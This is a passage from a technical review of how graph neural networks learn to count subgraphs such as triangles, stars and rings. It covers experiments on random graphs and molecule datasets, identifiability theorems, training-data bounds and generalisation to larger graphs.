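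### How a network can estimate triangles without counting them

An error of 0.123 is still much better than one might expect from a network that cannot count triangles. The likely reason is that graphs with more edges tend to have more triangles. Message-passing networks can compute the number of edges, e, and the number of three-node paths, P, exactly. For random graphs like those in the first dataset, the best linear estimate from these two numbers is

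$$\text{triangles} \approx 0.3\,P - 0.72\,e + 3.24.$$

In theory, the number of triangles in these graphs has a variance of 7.44. The number of edges accounts for 4.90 of this and the number of paths for another 1.43. The remaining 1.11 depends on which paths close into triangles. The formula therefore has an error of 1.11/7.44 = 0.149, and GIN and 2-IGN do only slightly better.

The number of edges is less informative in the second dataset, because graphs that started with the same number of nodes and the same degree still have the same number of edges as each other, such as 45 for the 30-node graphs. A network has to estimate differences within each group from the small differences in degree that the deletions leave. This probably explains why GIN's error rises to 0.47.

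The impossibility theorem may not be the direct cause of these errors. It relies on pairs of graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish, and such pairs are probably rare in both datasets, since few of the graphs are regular. If so, some message-passing network could give the right triangle count for nearly all 5,000 graphs, even if only by memorising them. But GIN had to learn from 1,500 graphs and predict the counts for 2,500 others, and memorising the training graphs does not help with that.

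### Errors that the theory does not predict

GCN fails even on stars, although it has been proved that some message-passing networks can count them. GCN scales each neighbour's state by the degrees of the two nodes, which in a regular graph amounts to averaging. Like other networks that average, it cannot distinguish an unlabelled four-cycle from the complete graph on four nodes, and only the complete graph contains three-leaf stars.

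This does not explain errors above 1. On the second dataset, GCN's errors were 1.82 and 2.63. It could have achieved an error of about 1 by outputting the average count for every graph, but training failed to find even this simple solution.

The 2-IGN results varied widely between seeds. On triangles in random graphs, the best run had an error of 0.098, but the median run had 0.985, which is hardly better than always guessing the average. GIN's best and median errors were almost equal, at 0.123 and 0.125. A 2-IGN can distinguish as many graphs as the best message-passing network, so its high median error comes from training.

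PPGN had trouble counting triangles with specified node colours. On random graphs its error was below 0.0001, but on the second dataset its best run had an error of 0.43. A test as strong as 3-WL can count such triangles, so limited expressive power does not explain this failure either.

PPGN gave good estimates, but not exact counts, of induced four-node patterns, which 3-WL cannot count. On random graphs, its best error was 0.007 for the triangle with one node attached and 0.021 for the four-cycle with a diagonal. LRP-1-3, which can count both, had errors below 0.001.

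### Molecules

Pellizzoni and colleagues trained a four-layer message-passing network on seven molecule datasets. They searched for patterns that occur in at least 25% of the molecules in every dataset. From these they chose the trees with five or six nodes and the patterns with a cycle and six or seven nodes, then added the less common five-atom ring, for a total of 14 patterns. Some datasets include extra information about each atom, such as whether it lies in a six-atom ring. The researchers kept only the atom and bond types so that the network could not get the answers directly from the input.

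They measured the error as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{\max(1, y_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is the true count in molecule i and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction. An error of 0.03 means that predictions are off by about 3% of the true count on average, with a true count of zero treated as 1. The scale differs from the one Chen and colleagues used, so the two sets of errors cannot be compared directly.

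| Dataset | Molecules | Lowest error of 14 patterns | Highest error of 14 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 0.007 | 0.167 |
| ZINC | 12,000 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Peptides-func | 15,535 | below 0.0005 | 0.029 |
| MCF-7 | 27,770 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| ogbg-molhiv | 41,127 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| ogbg-molpcba | 437,929 | below 0.0005 | below 0.0005 |
| PCQM-Contact | 529,434 | below 0.0005 | 0.006 |

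Mutagenicity is the clear exception, with errors of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.17 on three of its patterns. These results are weak, because always answering zero would give an error of 0.25 for a pattern that occurs in a quarter of the molecules. Mutagenicity is also the smallest dataset, with about 3,500 molecules for training, while the two largest datasets have some of the lowest errors.

Average errors may also hide mistakes on rare counts. Pellizzoni and colleagues treated each possible count as a class and measured how well the network separates pairs of classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ogbg-molpcba, one pattern scored as low as 0.90, even though its average error rounds to zero. This can happen if the network is nearly always right about common counts but less reliable about rare ones.

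### When a node's colour determines its neighbourhood

1-WL separates all non-isomorphic molecules in each of the seven datasets once its colours are stable. After three rounds, it distinguishes at least 98% of the isomorphism classes (groups of identical molecules). None of these datasets can therefore contain both decalin and bicyclopentyl, which 1-WL cannot tell apart.

This alone does not explain why the networks can learn to count. If 1-WL separates all graphs in a finite set, a message-passing network can compute any function on the set, but it may have to memorise every graph. Pellizzoni and colleagues therefore looked at individual nodes and their surroundings. They call a set of graphs (ℓ, k)-identifiable if any two nodes with the same colour after ℓ rounds have isomorphic egonets of radius k, under an isomorphism that maps one central node to the other.

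For example, the set containing a triangle with a two-node tail and a square with one node attached is (3, 1)-identifiable but not (2, 1)-identifiable. After two rounds, two corners of the triangle have the same colour as two corners of the square, because each has one neighbour of degree 2 and one of degree 3. But the radius-1 egonet of each of these triangle corners is a triangle, while that of each square corner is a three-node path. The third round gives the triangle corners a different colour from the square corners.

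Pellizzoni and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if a set of graphs is (ℓ, k)-identifiable, a message-passing network with ℓ layers can compute any function whose value at a node depends only on the node's egonet of radius k. The network needs on the order of $\eta^2 \ell$ weights, where η is the number of different colours that occur in the set after ℓ rounds.

On an (ℓ, k)-identifiable set, a network with ℓ layers can perform both the subgraph-count and the induced-subgraph-count of every pattern with radius at most k (Corollary 1). The radius of a pattern is the smallest r for which some node lies within r steps of all the others.

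1. Choose a node p of the pattern that lies within k steps of all the others. The number of copies in which a graph node u plays the role of p depends only on the egonet of u.
2. The colour of u after ℓ rounds determines this egonet, so it also determines the number of copies.
3. The network assigns the right number to each colour and adds up these numbers over all nodes. If the pattern has symmetries, it divides by a constant so that each copy counts once.

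In the example, the nodes of the two graphs have eight different colours after three rounds. To count triangles, a network can give the value 1/3 to each node with one of the two colours that occur in the triangle, and 0 to nodes with the other six colours. The node values add up to 1 for the first graph and 0 for the second.

Such a network recognises the triangle only by its surroundings, so it can fail on a new graph. For example, two copies of the triangle with its tail can be joined by replacing the two edges opposite the tails with crossed edges between the copies. This gives a six-cycle with tails on two opposite nodes. After every round, its nodes have the same colours as those of the two original copies, so the network outputs 2, although the new graph contains no triangles.

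### How often molecules meet the condition

Pellizzoni and colleagues measured the share of atoms whose colour determines their egonet. When the number of rounds exceeded the radius by two, this share was above 97% in every dataset for radii 1, 2 and 3. The following table gives the results after four rounds, one for each layer of the trained network.

| Dataset | Atoms identified, radius 2 | Molecules with all atoms identified, radius 2 | Atoms identified, radius 3 | Molecules with all atoms identified, radius 3 |
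|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 99.2% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 67.3% |
| ZINC | 99.5% | 93.4% | 98.1% | 78.1% |
| Peptides-func | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.1% | 14.3% |
| MCF-7 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 50.2% |
| ogbg-molhiv | 99.6% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 66.9% |
| ogbg-molpcba | 98.9% | 86.1% | 94.8% | 55.6% |
| PCQM-Contact | 97.3% | 80.5% | 84.8% | 37.3% |

The theorem requires every atom in the dataset to be identified, which almost never happens. But it still applies to the molecules whose atoms are all identified, and for radius 2 these are the large majority. A six-atom ring has radius 3, and in Peptides-func only 14% of the molecules meet the condition for this radius after four rounds. The network's errors on that dataset are still at most 0.029. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a colour that does not determine some distant part of the egonet may still determine how many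 rings pass through the atom.

Molecules meet the condition so often because they are irregular and carry labels. Atoms differ in type and in number of bonds, and information about these differences reaches each atom from all sides within a few rounds of message passing. In an unlabelled regular graph, all nodes keep the same colour, so a message-passing network has no differences between nodes to learn from.

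### How much training data counting requires

The network in Corollary 1 computes

$$f(G) = \sum_{c} w_c\, x_c(G),$$

where $x_c(G)$ is the number of nodes of G with colour c, and $w_c$ is the value that the network assigns to this colour. Learning to count therefore means finding one number for each of the η colours, no matter how large the graphs are.

Theorem 3 expresses this through the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can put the outputs above or below chosen thresholds in every possible combination. The number of training examples that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to it. The pseudo-dimension is at most η + 1 for the network in Corollary 1, but for a network that can memorise whole graphs it equals the number of graphs in the set, so there is no reason to expect that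 network to give correct answers on new graphs.

This explains how networks can learn to count, but the bound is too weak to account for most of the results. After four rounds, the 12,000 molecules in ZINC contain 144,592 different colours, while the training set has only 9,600 molecules. In six of the seven datasets, there are more colours than training molecules, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a four-layer network. The exception is Peptides-func, whose 2.3 million atoms have only 4,704 different colours.

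The trained networks probably do not learn a separate value for every colour. Many colours differ only in some distant atom that has no effect on the count, and a network that treats similar neighbourhoods alike needs far fewer examples. The bound does not account for this.

The number of colours may also help explain why random graphs are harder. In a large random graph, 1-WL gives almost every node its own colour, so most colours in a test graph never occurred in training. This lets 1-WL distinguish random graphs, but it also makes it difficult to learn a value for each colour. However, the two experiments also differ in that Chen and colleagues used fewer training graphs and smaller networks.

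### Colours in place of labels

Pellizzoni and colleagues give a second explanation, for trees. Message-passing networks can count a tree in all graphs if its labels differ in the right places, but most trees in molecules do not meet this condition because they contain several carbon atoms. However, a network can first compute colours for a molecule's atoms and use these in place of labels. It can then count every copy of the tree whose atoms have sufficiently different colours.

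In Mutagenicity, MCF-7 and ZINC, nearly all copies of the trees meet this condition after four rounds. In Peptides-func, one tree has no copy that ever meets it, yet the network counted all patterns in that dataset well. How it did so is an open question.

The researchers also checked that the networks do not simply estimate counts from degrees, as GIN seems to have done on random graphs. They generated 2,000 graphs with 96 nodes and 120 edges each, all with the same list of degrees and therefore the same number of stars of each size. They used the degrees as node labels and chose five trees that satisfy the label condition. The average errors for these trees were between 0 and 0.14 copies, so the networks must have used information beyond the list of degrees.

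### Larger graphs and longer cycles

In these experiments, the test graphs came from the same source as the training graphs. *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to count triangles in artificial graphs with 50 to 200 nodes, then tested them on graphs with up to 700. Only three of the nine architectures did well on graphs of the original size: the graph transformer GPS, GIN, and Neural Sheaf Diffusion, which learns how to transform the information that passes along each edge. On larger graphs, GPS remained accurate but GIN did not. Neural Sheaf Diffusion remained accurate on graphs with 250 to 400 nodes but ran out of memory on the largest.

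One would expect a network that estimates triangles from other counts to fail as GIN did. For random graphs with 100 nodes and the same average degree of 2.7, the formula for ten-node random graphs gives 14 triangles on average, but the true average is 3.3. The number of three-node paths grows with the graph, while the chance that a path closes into a triangle falls. Van Langendonck and colleagues did not test whether GIN estimated triangles from other counts.

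The *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have done less theoretical work on test graphs that differ from the training graphs than on those from the same source. It describes a 2021 result showing that when the local structure of graphs changes with their size, training can settle on a solution that fits small graphs but fails on large ones. In terms of Corollary 1, a larger graph causes no difficulty if all its colours occurred in training, but the network has learned no value for new colours.

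The choice of input features also matters. *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026) fits a linear model to random graphs with ten nodes and applies it to larger ones. The model's features are normalised statistics of small subgraphs, which keep their meaning as the graph grows. With such features, larger graphs are not necessarily harder, because additional nodes give more information about the same quantities.

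*End-to-End Subgraph Detection with GraphDETR* (Chen, Schulz and Borgwardt, 2026) studies the related task of finding every copy of a pattern and marking its nodes. GraphDETR combines a graph network with a transformer that outputs a list of copies. The scores below are average precision in per cent, where a copy counts as found only if all its nodes are correct. NeuralWalker is a network that reads random walks through the graph.

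| Task | GCN | GIN | GPS | NeuralWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles with 3–8 nodes, in graphs with 40 nodes | 92.3 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| Cycles with 11–16 nodes, in graphs with 200 nodes | 42.8 | 41.5 | 83.7 | 91.9 |
| Cycles with 27–32 nodes, in graphs with 1,000 nodes | 10.5 | 4.8 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Complete graphs with 20 nodes, in graphs with 590 nodes | 92.5 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 92.6 |

Every system does much worse on the longest cycles, and GCN and GIN already struggle with cycles of 11 to 16 nodes. Complete graphs with 20 nodes are easy by comparison, although only a very high level of k-WL can count them on all graphs. Every node in a complete graph neighbours every other, and in this dataset complete graphs stand out from their sparse surroundings. When trained on 40-node graphs and tested on larger ones, all four systems become much worse at finding cycles.

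However, the scores of GCN and GIN on short cycles are not evidence about plain message passing, because in the paper's main experiments every node also receives the probabilities that a random walk returns to it after various numbers of steps. These features already go beyond 1-WL, since a walk can return after exactly three steps only if the node lies in a triangle.

### Why more expressive networks still often do better

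Pellizzoni and colleagues conclude that the seven datasets almost never require a network stronger than 1-WL. 1-WL separates all the molecules in these datasets, so its limits cannot explain a network's failure to fit a molecular property. Yet stronger networks often predict molecular properties more accurately. Pellizzoni and colleagues leave the reason open, but suggest that such networks may need fewer examples or be easier to train.

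The ZINC results of Bouritsas and colleagues support this suggestion. Adding ring counts to a message-passing network nearly halved its error, although 1-WL can already distinguish every pair of different molecules in the dataset. With the counts supplied as input, the network didn't have to infer them from about 10,000 training molecules.

More data has not always closed the gap at the scales tested so far. Chen, Schulz and Borgwardt trained GIN and their own network, NeuralWalker, to find functional groups in up to 2.8 million molecules. Both improved steadily with more data, but NeuralWalker's lead did not shrink. The researchers attribute this to NeuralWalker's structure, although the experiment cannot separate expressive power from other differences, such as how far information travels in each layer.

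More expressive power can also make results worse, because a network that distinguishes more graphs has more ways to fit accidental features of the training set. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis by Franks and co-workers in which greater expressive power helps only if it increases the margin, the distance the network puts between graphs of different classes. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) relates the error on a test graph to how much its structure differs from that of the training graphs. One of its test tasks is to decide whether the combined number of triangles and four-cycles in a random graph is above the median. On three real datasets, its theoretical bound followed the same trend as the measured gap between training and test error. The bound is of order $10^4$, compared with $10^{16}$ for earlier ones, but it is still too large to predict the size of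 the error, so it can indicate only which graphs will be harder.
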